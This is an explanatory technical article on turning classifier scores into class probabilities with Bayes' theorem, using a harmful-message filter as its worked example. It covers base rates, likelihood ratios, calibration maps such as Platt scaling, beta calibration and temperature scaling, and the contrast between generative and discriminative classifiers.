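# Turning classifier scores into class probabilities with Bayes' theorem

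## Priors, likelihoods and what a classifier's score can mean

A classifier is a procedure, now usually a trained statistical model, that sorts cases into classes, such as harmful and harmless messages or ill and healthy patients. Most classifiers first give each case a number, the score, and then compare it with a cut-off. People who have to act on the result often want a slightly different number, the probability that the case belongs to the class. The standard way to turn the score into this probability is Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability first published in the 1760s in a posthumous essay by the English cleric Thomas Bayes. Disagreements about this calculation concern the numbers that go into it.

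Take a filter that screens messages. It flags 90% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones, and 1% of all messages are harmful. Among 10,000 messages the counts then come out like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged messages, 90 are harmful, so a flagged message has a 15.4% probability of being harmful. Of the 9,415 unflagged messages, 10 are harmful, or about 0.1%. A flag raises the probability of harm about fifteenfold from the base rate of 1%, but a flagged message is still probably harmless.

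The 1% is the base rate, the share of a population that belongs to the class. It is a prior when used as the probability that a message is harmful before the filter has run. The 90% is the filter's sensitivity, and the 5% is its false positive rate. The 15.4% is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that belong to the class. It is also a posterior, the general name for a probability that takes the evidence into account.

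It is easy to mistake the 90% for the 15.4%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reports that physicians asked how probable cancer is after a positive mammogram have given the test's sensitivity instead. A conditional probability and its inverse can differ greatly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), about 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8% of Americans of that age died that year.

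Working with counts instead of probabilities makes the mistake less likely. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* reproduces a version of the mammogram problem by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage that has the same structure as the message filter. Of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of these get a positive mammogram, as do 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. So 80 of the 1,030 women with positive results, or 7.8%, have cancer. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which about 4% of people solve such problems when given conditional probabilities, and about 24% when given counts.

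### The theorem in two forms

Write P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. The probability that H and E are both true equals P(E | H) × P(H), and it also equals P(H | E) × P(E). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(E) gives Bayes' theorem. Since E can occur either with H or without it, P(E) splits into two parts, and the theorem becomes:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [ P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H) ]

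For the filter, H is "the message is harmful" and E is "the filter flagged it". The numerator is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. The denominator is 0.009 plus 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495, which comes to 0.0585, so P(H | E) is 0.009/0.0585, or 15.4% again. The numerator and denominator are the counts from the table divided by 10,000.

Statisticians call P(E | H) the likelihood of H on the evidence. The term can be confusing because "likelihood" just means probability in everyday English. In a classifier, it is the probability of the observed evidence if the case belongs to a given class. Sensitivity is the likelihood of a flag under the harmful class, and the false positive rate is its likelihood under the harmless class. The two need not add up to one (here they add up to 0.95), because they describe different groups of messages.

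The other form uses odds, the probability of a class divided by the probability of its absence. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the theorem for H by the theorem for not-H makes P(E) cancel, and what remains is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is P(E | H)/P(E | not H). For a flag, this is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, or 0.90/0.05 = 18. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 99 by 18 gives 18 to 99, which is a probability of 18/(18 + 99), or about 15.4%. The absence of a flag is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, which lowers the same prior odds to about 1 to 940.

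The odds form of Bayes' theorem separates the prior odds, which describe the population, from the likelihood ratio, which describes the filter. Two reviewers may disagree about how common harmful messages are but agree on how often the filter flags harmful and harmless messages. If so, any disagreement about whether a flagged message is harmful comes entirely from their priors.

Bayes' theorem can also be used to find the likelihood ratio needed for a chosen posterior probability. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) asks how strong a "high risk" label from the tools US courts use to predict violent re-arrest before trial must be to be right at least half the time. Being right half the time means posterior odds of 1, so at a base rate of 1% the likelihood ratio must reach 99. For a label to be right nine times in ten, it must reach 891. The message filter's likelihood ratio of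 18 is too low for either at that base rate.

### Three posteriors for one message

The 15.4% is the probability of harm given a flag. A flag records only that the score cleared the cut-off, so a message that barely cleared it and a message far above it both get 15.4%.

Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, give a medical example in which the posterior depends heavily on whether one uses the exact reading or only the positive result. They assume that 10% of the people tested have diabetes. Fasting blood sugar follows a bell curve in each group, with an average of 89.7 mg/dL in healthy people and 99.7 in patients, and a reading of 98 or more counts as positive. About 60% of patients and 5% of healthy people test positive, so a positive test has a likelihood ratio of 12 and gives a posterior of 57%. For a reading of exactly 98, the likelihood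 ratio is the height of the patients' curve at 98 divided by the height of the healthy curve there. This is only 2.68, which gives a posterior of about 23%. A reading of 105 gives about 86%. The 57% is an average over everyone who tests positive, so a doctor who knows the actual reading has no reason to use it. They add that medical authors have repeatedly confused the two likelihood ratios, and concede that the ratio for an exact value is hard to obtain without a large database.

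Even the exact score only summarizes the message. Suppose that 100 of the 585 flagged messages have the score 0.95, and that 70 of these 100 are harmful. The posterior given that score is 70%. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 contain a link to an unfamiliar website and 48 of those are harmful, while 22 of the 50 without a link are harmful. For someone who has read the message, the posterior is 96% if it contains a link and 44% if it doesn't, and further details of the text would change it again.

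So a message with a score of 0.95 can have a posterior of 15.4% given the flag, 70% given the score and 96% given the text (or as much of it as the link captures). All three are correct. They differ because they are based on different amounts of information, and none of them equals the score itself.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give separate symbols to the score (S), the probability of the class given the score (C) and the probability of the class given the whole input (Q). In their example, a classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of patients. Exactly 60% of the group may have cancer even if everybody in one subgroup has it and only 20% of another do. They find that researchers regularly confuse S, C and Q, partly because "posterior probability" can refer to more than one of them, and partly because researchers who define the terms correctly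 then assume that C and Q are close. An analyst with enough labelled messages can estimate C by counting, but Q is much harder to estimate because hardly any two messages are alike.

A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases it scores p, a share p belong to the class. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, give the example that messages with a "70% chance of spam" should turn out to be spam 70% of the time. Calibration therefore concerns C, not Q. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, point out that a system is perfectly calibrated but useless if it always outputs the prior, as a filter that scored every message 0.01 would.

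Two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent if, once the class is known, learning one does not change the probability of the other. A flag and a complaint from the recipient would be conditionally independent if flagged harmful messages drew complaints exactly as often as unflagged harmful ones, and if the same held among harmless messages.

The filter in the example is not calibrated, since only 70% of the messages with a score of 0.95 are harmful. A calibration map, a function fitted on labelled cases to turn scores into calibrated probabilities, would replace 0.95 with 0.70. It would not remove the gap between 96% and 44%, because the messages on both sides have the same score.

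### Belief and frequency

Suppose a well-made filter gives a message a probability of 0.9. Philosophers have long argued over two common interpretations of that number.

One way to read a probability is as a degree of belief. Bruno de Finetti defined it in terms of betting (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*). Someone who gives a message a 0.9 probability of being harmful would consider 90 cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it is. On this reading, a single message can have a probability of being harmful, and two sensible people may give it different probabilities.

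The other way to read the score is as a frequency among similar cases, so that 90% of all messages like this one are harmful. The UK's Met Office used to explain its rain forecasts this way, in a passage that Silva Filho and colleagues quote. Rain should follow on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, so a single dry day did not prove the forecast wrong. The frequentist Richard von Mises took this reading further and held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person.

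The frequency reading also requires deciding which cases count as similar, which philosophers call the reference class problem. A man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether he is grouped with men, non-smokers or philosophy professors. Likewise, the three posteriors for the message use three different reference classes: flagged messages, messages with a score of 0.95, and messages with that score and an unfamiliar link.

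The two readings of a score, as an observed share and as a degree of belief, are connected. A person who treats a source as an expert on a question should adopt the expert's probability on learning it. In symbols, P(A | pr(A) = x) = x, where P is the person's probability and pr is the expert's. The calibration condition has the same form, with the score in place of the expert's probability and an observed share in place of the person's belief. Calibration therefore gives someone who knows only a message's score a good reason to believe the score. That reason no longer holds once the person knows more. For example, a reviewer who has opened the message and found an explicit threat in it should not keep a probability of 0.9 just because the filter assigned it.

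How we interpret probability also affects what a prior means. A prior interpreted as a frequency is the base rate of some population, so it can be wrong. If it is instead a degree of belief, there may be no single correct value, and it is reasonable to ask whose belief the calculation should use.

### Four assumptions and three views

The example assumed things that can't be taken for granted in practice. Reading a score as a probability assumes that the score is accurate, but a filter might give 0.95 to messages that are harmful only 70% of the time. The prior must also be right for the messages the filter receives. If 10% of messages were harmful instead of 1%, the same flag would give a posterior of 67%. A formula can convert a score from one prior to another.

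The likelihoods must also stay the same between testing and use. If harmless messages changed in style and the false positive rate rose from 5% to 10%, the posterior for a flagged message would drop from 15.4% to 8.3% with no change in the base rate. When several pieces of evidence bear on one message, none should be counted twice. A second filter that copied the first would add no information, yet multiplying by 18 again would raise the posterior from 15.4% to 77%. Methods that multiply likelihood ratios freely, such as naive Bayes, assume that the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given the class, which rules out this double counting.

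Practitioners disagree about which of these assumptions to rely on. Some hold that a discriminative classifier, which is trained to predict the class directly from the input, already outputs the posterior, though its scores may need calibration. Others prefer to build a generative classifier, which models how each class produces inputs, and combine it with an explicit prior using Bayes' theorem to get the posterior. A third group wants the classifier's makers to report only a likelihood ratio and let whoever makes the decision supply the prior.

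## The view that a trained classifier already outputs the posterior

People who hold this view would not apply Bayes' theorem to a classifier's score, because they think the score is already a posterior. In their view, a filter trained on enough labelled messages outputs the probability that a message is harmful, so multiplying its score by the base rate would count the base rate twice.

The classic argument comes from Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*. They thought researchers often misread the outputs of neural networks, which are models made of layers of simple connected units. Some researchers took the outputs for likelihoods, while others took them for yes-or-no answers and assumed that an output far from both 0 and 1 meant the network needed more training.

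Training can produce a probability even though the training data contain only labels, 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose 100 training messages look identical to the filter and 70 of them are harmful. The filter must give all 100 the same score, y. If training penalizes the squared distance between score and label, the total penalty is 70(1 − y)² + 30y². This is 30 at y = 1, 27.25 at y = 0.95 and 25 at y = 0.5. It is lowest, at 21, when y = 0.7, the share of the messages that are harmful.

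### Why the lowest cost falls at the posterior

The general proof follows the same idea. Let X be the input and C_1 to C_M the classes, and let the network have one output y_i(X) for each class. The targets are "one of M": d_i is 1 for the class that X belongs to and 0 for every other class. The squared-error cost is

E{ Σ_i [y_i(X) − d_i]² }

where E means the average over the whole population of inputs and labels. Now hold X fixed. The outputs are then fixed too, but d_i can still vary, because identical inputs may belong to different classes. Expanding the square gives, for each class,

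y_i² − 2 y_i E[d_i | X] + E[d_i² | X]

and adding and subtracting E[d_i | X]² turns this into

(y_i − E[d_i | X])² + var(d_i | X)

The variance term does not depend on the output, so training cannot change it. The squared term is zero when y_i = E[d_i | X] and positive otherwise. Since d_i is either 1 or 0, its average given X is

1 × P(C_i | X) + 0 × [1 − P(C_i | X)] = P(C_i | X)

which is the posterior. The argument works at each X separately, so a network that can set its outputs freely at every X has the lowest possible cost when it outputs the posterior everywhere. In the example, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 per message, which accounts for the whole penalty of 21 left over at y = 0.7.

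Most classifiers today train on a different cost, the cross-entropy:

−Σ_i { d_i log y_i + (1 − d_i) log(1 − y_i) }

Hold X fixed again and write P for P(C_i | X). The average cost for one class is

−P log y − (1 − P) log(1 − y)

The slope of the expected cross-entropy with respect to y is −P/y + (1 − P)/(1 − y), which is zero only when P(1 − y) = (1 − P)y, that is, when y = P. The second derivative, P/y² + (1 − P)/(1 − y)², is always positive, so this point is a minimum. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does. A harmful message with a score of 0.01 has a squared error of 0.98 and a cross-entropy of 4.6. If the score drops to 0.0001, the squared error barely changes but the cross-entropy doubles to 9.2. Both expected losses still have their minimum at y = P.

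The result is stronger than calibration. In the earlier example, a network at the minimum would give 0.96 to the messages with an unfamiliar link and 0.44 to those without.

This view also changes how a user should read a middling output. An output of 0.6 may be exactly right if the two classes overlap at that input. Richard and Lippmann point out that posteriors make some decisions simple, such as when to refer a case to a person. If misreading the amount on a check costs more than having someone look at it, the bank can refer every check for which no posterior reaches a threshold. They also suggest testing whether a network's outputs add up to one and whether each output, averaged over the training data, equals that class's share of the data.

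### Proper scoring rules

Squared error and cross-entropy are both proper scoring rules. Here "score" means the penalty on a forecast, not the number a classifier gives a case. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) considers a label that is 1 with probability v*. It defines a loss as proper if a forecast of v* gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Averaged over cases, squared error is also known as the Brier score, and cross-entropy as log loss.

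Not every sensible-looking loss is proper. Suppose training penalized the absolute difference between score and label instead of its square. For messages that are harmful 70% of the time, the expected penalty for a score y would be 0.7(1 − y) + 0.3y, or 0.7 − 0.4y. This is 0.42 at the true probability of 0.7 but only 0.30 at y = 1, so training would push the score toward 1. The error rate is proper but not strictly proper. With a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all lead to the same decision, which is wrong 30% of the time, so minimizing the error rate doesn't favor 0.7 over the other two.

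Błasiok and colleagues also prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its scores would lower its expected loss. The filter from the first section fails this test because replacing its scores of 0.95 with 0.70 would cut the squared error on those 100 messages from 27.25 to 21.

This condition is much weaker than the one in Richard and Lippmann's proof. A classifier can be far from optimal and still be calibrated, as long as relabelling its scores would not reduce its expected error. Błasiok and colleagues show that a classifier is nearly calibrated if relabelling could reduce that error only slightly. If gentle relabelling, by functions without sudden jumps, could lower the expected squared error by at most 0.01, then the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1, the square root of 0.01.

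### Simulations with known posteriors

A proof about the lowest possible loss doesn't show that a real network gets near it, so Richard and Lippmann constructed classification problems with a single number as input and true posteriors they could calculate. In one problem, three classes had bell-curve distributions that differed only in their averages. In the other, each of two classes was an even mix of two bell curves, centered on −4 and 2 for one class and on −2 and 4 for the other. The classes alternate along the line, so each class's true posterior crosses one half three times, and a curve that only rises could not fit it.

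They trained three kinds of network with 4,000 samples per class and equal class proportions. One was a multilayer perceptron with a single layer of 24 hidden nodes. The outputs of all three closely matched the true posteriors where inputs were common. The outputs also added up to about one there, although nothing in the training required them to.

The fit was poor where inputs were rare in every class, because an error at an input that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the average cost. One kind of network gave erratic outputs there, and another's outputs dropped to zero regardless of the true posterior. The perceptron did best. Adding nodes to cover the rare regions often made the overall fit worse.

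The fit also worsened with fewer samples (3,000 and then 1,000 per class) or fewer hidden nodes (12 and then 4). Changing the cost function made little difference, but the results were fairly sensitive to the step size, which sets how far each training update moves the weights.

The simulations show that ordinary training can find the posterior when the data cover the inputs well, as thousands of samples on a single line do. But text messages can vary in so many ways that nearly every new one is rare in some respect, and the simulations give no reason to trust a score for a kind of message that hardly appears in the training data.

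### Why the theorem can hold and the score still be wrong

Richard and Lippmann conclude that the estimates are accurate only if there is enough training data, the network is complex enough to represent the posterior, and the training data reflect the true class proportions and the true distribution of inputs within each class.

Developers often break the third condition on purpose by training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, because harmful ones are scarce. The resulting filter outputs the posterior for a base rate of 50%. It would give a message with a likelihood ratio of 18 a score of 18/19, or about 95%, but at a base rate of 1% the posterior is 15.4%. Richard and Lippmann correct for this by dividing each output by the class's share of the training data and multiplying by its true share. They also warn against selecting frequently confused cases for training, because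 this distorts the distribution of inputs within each class.

The first condition fails when a network overfits. The proof concerns the average cost over the whole population, but training lowers the average over a finite sample. In the example, 100 messages looked identical, so the filter had to give them all the same score, and 0.7 minimized the cost. If every training message is different and the network is flexible enough, it can give 1 to each of the 70 harmful messages and 0 to each of the 30 harmless ones, which reduces its training cost to zero. These scores are the correct probabilities for the sample, where each distinct message is either always or never harmful, but not for the population. A new message that resembles the harmful ones then gets a score near 1 even if only 70% of such messages are harmful.

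*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes how logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, becomes over-confident. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total z through the curve 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If some set of weights separates the two classes in the training data perfectly, scaling those weights up always lowers the training loss. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, and the curve becomes almost a step from 0 to 1.

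They also prove that logistic regression is overconfident even when its assumptions are true and it has far more samples than weights. With d weights and n samples, its scores above 0.5 exceed the true frequency by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. The fitted weights always point in a slightly different direction from the true ones, so part of the variation in the score is noise. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and no penalty on large weights, and Bai and colleagues note that such a penalty will generally reduce the overconfidence. Large networks can be much more overconfident. The paper cites a 2017 result in which an image classifier had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%.

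A model that is too simple breaks the second condition, and more data doesn't help. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, two equally common classes are spread evenly, the first between −3 and 1 and the second between −1 and 3. The true posterior of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only produce a smooth rising curve. The best such curve gives an input just below 1 a score of about 0.8, although its true posterior is 0.5. A model that gave every input 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but it would have a higher loss because it doesn't separate the classes at all.

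So minimizing a proper loss within a limited family of models can make calibration worse in exchange for better separation. Błasiok and colleagues argue that deep networks are less prone to this, because a few extra layers could carry out any simple relabelling of the scores. If relabelling would lower the loss, training should already have produced it. They add that this applies to the training loss, whereas calibration depends on the loss on new cases. The two losses differed greatly for older image classifiers trained on small datasets, and are much closer for models trained on huge ones. They present this as a heuristic explanation of why some large networks are well calibrated.

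### Repairing the score with a calibration map

The usual fix for all these failures is to keep the classifier and correct its scores. The developer fits a calibration map to labelled cases not used in training, then applies it to every later score. The cases must be new because an overfitted classifier separates its own training cases better than it separates new ones. The developer usually has few such cases, so the map has to be simple.

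The table gives four common maps. In it, s is the score, and z_k is the logarithm of the score for class k when there are several classes.

| Map | Formula | Can correct | Cannot correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 1 / (1 + exp(As + B)) | Scores on any scale, if the distortion is S-shaped | Scores that crowd towards 0 and 1; it distorts scores that are already right |
| Isotonic regression | The rising step function m with the smallest Σ (label − m(s))² | Any distortion that keeps cases in the right order | Wrong order; it is unreliable with few cases |
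| Temperature scaling | exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T) | General overconfidence or underconfidence | A bias towards one class |
| Beta calibration | 1 / (1 + e^(−c) (1 − s)^b / s^a) | S-shaped and inverse S-shaped distortions, including lopsided ones | Wrong order, or more irregular shapes |

Platt devised his method for support vector machines, which draw a boundary between two classes and score each case by its distance to one side or the other. The score can be any number, so it can't be read as a probability. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, explains how to fit A and B. The best values minimize the log loss, computed with slightly softened labels. With N harmful cases, each has a target of (N + 1)/(N + 2) instead of 1, so with eight harmful cases the target is 0.9. With N harmless cases, each has a target of 1/(N + 2) instead of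 0. The softened labels keep the curve from becoming a step when the scores separate the two classes perfectly. The paper also identifies an error in Platt's published code and replaces his fitting procedure with one that always converges.

### Where Platt's curve comes from

Platt's formula is Bayes' theorem applied to scores that follow bell curves. Suppose that scores in the positive class are normally distributed with mean +1 and variance 1, and scores in the negative class with mean −1 and variance 1. The density of a score s is proportional to exp(−(s − 1)²/2) in the first class and to exp(−(s + 1)²/2) in the second, with the same constant in front. Dividing one by the other removes the constant, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

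[(s + 1)² − (s − 1)²] / 2 = 4s/2 = 2s

The squared terms cancel, leaving a linear function of s. If the classes are equally common, the posterior odds are e^(2s) and the posterior is 1/(1 + e^(−2s)). This is Platt's formula with A = −2 and B = 0.

At a base rate of 1%, the posterior odds are e^(2s)/99. A remains −2, but B becomes log 99, or about 4.6. A score of 1 then gives a posterior of 6.9%, compared with 88% when the classes are equally common. So the B in Platt scaling includes a prior, which is the base rate of the cases used to fit the map.

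Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, give the general version. For any two normal distributions with the same variance, the log likelihood ratio is a linear function of the score s. Its slope is the distance between the means divided by the variance, and it crosses zero halfway between them. If the variances differ, the squared terms don't cancel, and the right map needs a term in s², which a newer method, quadratic scaling, adds.

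The scores do not have to be normally distributed, because only the ratio of the two distributions matters. In *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, Platt started from scores that were far from normal but looked roughly exponential near the boundary. The logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line, and the difference between two straight lines is also a straight line, which leads to the same formula.

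### Skewed scores and beta calibration

Many classifiers give scores between 0 and 1, which can't be normally distributed because a normal distribution has no upper or lower limit. Some also push their scores towards 0 or 1. Naive Bayes does this when its inputs repeat each other, because it treats them as independent. Kull and colleagues show that if one input is copied k times and the true probability is x, naive Bayes raises the odds to the power k and outputs x^k / (x^k + (1 − x)^k). With three copies, a true probability of 0.7 becomes a score of 0.93.

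The map that undoes this distortion is steep at both ends and flat in the middle. It should take a score of 0.5 to a probability of 0.5, 0.93 to 0.7, and 0.999 to 0.91. Platt's curve is steepest at its midpoint and flattens towards the ends, so no choice of A and B can fit this map. The curve can't reproduce a straight line either, so it distorts scores that were already calibrated. In one of Kull and colleagues' tests, on scores from AdaBoost (a method that combines many weak classifiers), Platt scaling raised the log loss from 0.041 to 0.053.

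Beta calibration replaces the bell curves with beta distributions. These are defined only between 0 and 1 and can pile up at either end. The density of a score s is proportional to s^(α − 1) (1 − s)^(β − 1), where α and β set the shape. Dividing the density for the positive class by that for the negative class gives a likelihood ratio of

e^c × s^a / (1 − s)^b

where a and b are differences between the shape parameters of the two classes and c collects the constants. With equal priors this ratio equals the posterior odds, and turning the odds into a probability gives the formula in the table. Taking logarithms gives a log likelihood ratio of a log s − b log(1 − s) + c, so any logistic regression program can fit the map if its two inputs are log s and −log(1 − s).

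Setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 leaves every score unchanged, so the map can preserve the scores of a calibrated classifier. Setting a = b = 1/3 exactly undoes the effect of the three copied inputs. When a and b differ, the map can correct a classifier that gives extreme scores to one class and moderate scores to the other. When they are equal, beta calibration is the same as Platt scaling applied to the log-odds of the score. Much of Platt scaling's trouble with skewed scores therefore comes from applying it to the raw scores instead of their log-odds.

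Kull and colleagues tested the maps on 41 public datasets with seven classifiers. Beta calibration did significantly better than Platt scaling for naive Bayes, one version of AdaBoost, logistic regression and multilayer perceptrons. For support vector machines and another version of AdaBoost, whose scores bunch around 0.5, the difference was not significant. No method was ever significantly better than beta calibration.

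### Steps, temperatures and a comparison

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm sorts the cases by score and merges neighbors that break this rule, giving each the average of their values. Suppose six messages, from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third label is higher than the fourth, so the algorithm replaces both with 0.5. The calibrated values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

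This can fit both Platt's S shape and its reverse, but it needs more data than the other maps. As the example shows, it can also give cases with different scores the same probability, which loses some of the classifier's ranking. At the ends of the scale, it can assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 based on two messages, which is too little evidence for certainty.

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, T, and is popular for networks with many classes. The formula in the table, without T, is the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes, so the network's accuracy stays the same.

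With two classes, the method divides the log-odds of the score by T. A T of 3.5 would correct the message filter's 0.95 to 0.70, but it would also raise 0.05 to 0.30, because the method treats high and low scores symmetrically. A filter for rare harmful messages shouldn't give its lowest-scoring messages a higher probability of being harmful. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is, so correcting a filter that favours one class requires an added constant like Platt's B.

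Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, compared dozens of maps in nearly 2,000 experiments. They ranked the maps by improvement in Brier score rather than by calibration error alone, because a map can lower calibration error by making the scores less informative. For two-class problems, the best three on average were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds, and beta calibration. Platt scaling applied directly to the probabilities made older kinds of model worse on tabular data. Smooth maps did better than stepped ones, including standard isotonic regression.

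For the older models on tabular data with two classes, no method consistently beat the uncorrected scores. For image classifiers with several classes, more than 80% of the maps beat the uncorrected scores on average. Two methods whose number of parameters grows with the square of the number of classes did little better than temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, T. The experiments did not include language models.

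Berta and colleagues also explain why applying a function to the scores cannot make the strongest form of the view true. A proper loss has two parts, calibration error and refinement error, which measures how poorly the scores separate the classes. Applying a function to the scores can never lower refinement error. It leaves that error unchanged if it gives different scores different values, and can raise it if it merges them. Getting from a calibrated score to the posterior given the whole input therefore takes a better classifier.

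## The view that each class should be modelled and Bayes' theorem applied

A discriminative classifier can learn to tell harmful messages from harmless ones without learning what either kind looks like as a whole. People who prefer generative classifiers start with that larger task. They train one model of harmful messages and one of harmless messages, and each gives the probability of a particular message within its class. Bayes' theorem then combines these likelihoods with a prior:

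P(c | x) = p(x | c) P(c) / Σ_k p(x | k) P(k)

Here x is the whole input, c is the class, and the sum runs over all classes. *What Language is This?* (2026) gives a simple example: to identify the language of a sentence, a developer can train one text model per language, compute the sentence's probability under each, and divide each probability by their sum. The paper's formula treats all languages as equally common, so the priors cancel.

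### A Gaussian classifier step by step

Suppose a developer measures only one thing about each message, the percentage of its words that appear on a list of threatening terms. Among labelled examples, harmful messages average 8 and harmless ones average 4. In both classes the values follow a bell curve (a normal, or Gaussian, distribution) with a standard deviation of 2. The height of such a curve at x is

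1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²))

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. A new message comes in at 9. The harmful curve has a height of 0.176 there, and the harmless curve has a height of 0.0088. With a base rate of 1%, the developer multiplies these by 0.01 and 0.99 to get 0.00176 and 0.00868. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives a posterior of 16.9%.

As with Platt's curve, equal variances make the log likelihood ratio a linear function, here x − 6. The log of the prior odds is −4.6, so the log posterior odds are x − 10.6. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) derives the version for many measurements. If both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how the measurements vary together, the log posterior odds are βᵀx + τ, with

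β = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

τ = log(π₁/π₀) − ½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀)

The priors π₁ and π₀ appear only in τ. Logistic regression has the same form, but it finds the weights that best predict the labels, whereas the Gaussian classifier calculates them from the means and covariances of the classes.

### What the class models make possible

The prior is a separate number, so a user can replace it without retraining. At a base rate of 10%, the message above has a posterior of 69%.

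Class models also help when part of the input is missing. Of the 100 messages with a score of 0.95 in the first section, 48 are harmful and contain an unfamiliar link, 22 are harmful without one, 2 are harmless with one and 28 are harmless without one. If an app strips out links before the filter runs, a generative model can add 48 + 22 for harmful and 2 + 28 for harmless, which gives a posterior of 70%. A discriminative classifier trained on complete messages gives only the probability of harm with a link, 96%, and without one, 44%. Averaging these also requires the proportion of messages with links. The sum is valid only if the app strips links regardless of class. If it stripped them mainly from suspicious messages, a missing link would itself be evidence.

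The class models can also show that an input fits no class. If 30% of a message's words are on the threat list, the log posterior odds are 19.4, so the Gaussian classifier gives a probability of almost 1 that the message is harmful. But 30% is 11 standard deviations above the harmful average, and both densities are practically zero. The message might be a copy of the threat list that one moderator sent to another. A developer who checks the densities can send such a message to a person, while the posterior alone would not show the problem. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) notes that in the extreme case the posterior may be undefined, because an input with zero probability under the model makes the denominator zero.

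### Vapnik's objection and the amount of data

The main argument against generative classifiers is that they solve a harder problem than they need to. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik advised never solving "a more general problem as an intermediate step". With 100 measurements per message, a Gaussian classifier must estimate 200 averages and 5,050 variances and covariances. The posterior depends on only 101 numbers, which logistic regression estimates directly. A model of whole texts must also learn spelling, names and grammar, most of which are the same in both classes and so cancel out of the likelihood ratio.

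Ng and Jordan (2001) quote Vapnik's advice in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* and test the common belief behind it, that discriminative classifiers are almost always better. They compare logistic regression with its generative counterpart, naive Bayes, which also draws a straight boundary between the classes. Logistic regression approaches the best possible straight boundary as the data grow, so in the long run its error can't be higher than naive Bayes's.

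Naive Bayes may get close to its own limit much sooner, because it estimates each feature separately by counting. With n yes-or-no features and two classes, there are 2n probabilities to estimate. The chance that one of them is off by more than ε after m examples of its class is at most 2exp(−2ε²m), so the chance that any of them is off is at most 4n exp(−2ε²m). For 95% confidence that all the estimates are within 0.1, 100 features require about 450 examples per class, and 10,000 features require only about 680. The number of examples grows with the logarithm of n, whereas logistic regression may need a number proportional to n. Small errors in many estimates can still add up to inaccurate predictions. Ng and Jordan show that the predictions also get close to their limit quickly if most features carry some information about the class and aren't too strongly correlated.

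In Ng and Jordan's experiments on 15 public datasets, naive Bayes usually did better with few examples, and logistic regression then caught up and often overtook it. In a few cases, mostly with small datasets, logistic regression never caught up. The result depends on the generative model being simple. Bradley Efron's earlier analysis used Gaussian classes with a full covariance matrix, and estimating that matrix alone requires a number of examples proportional to n. He found no such large difference in learning speed. Xue and Titterington (2008) later also challenged Ng and Jordan's findings.

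### When the likelihood model is wrong

The extra assumptions that let a generative classifier learn quickly can also make its posteriors wrong. Suppose, as in the derivation of Platt's curve, that scores are normally distributed with a mean of +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, and that the two classes are equally common. If a developer assumes a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, as that derivation did, but the true value is 2, the model gives a case with a score of 2 a posterior probability of about 0.98 of being positive, when the correct value is about 0.73.

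Under the developer's model, the log likelihood ratio is 2s, so the likelihood ratio is e⁴, or about 54.6, and the posterior is 98.2%. The case is actually half a standard deviation from the positive average and one and a half from the negative average, so the true likelihood ratio is e^(−1/8)/e^(−9/8) = e, or about 2.7, and the correct posterior is 73.1%.

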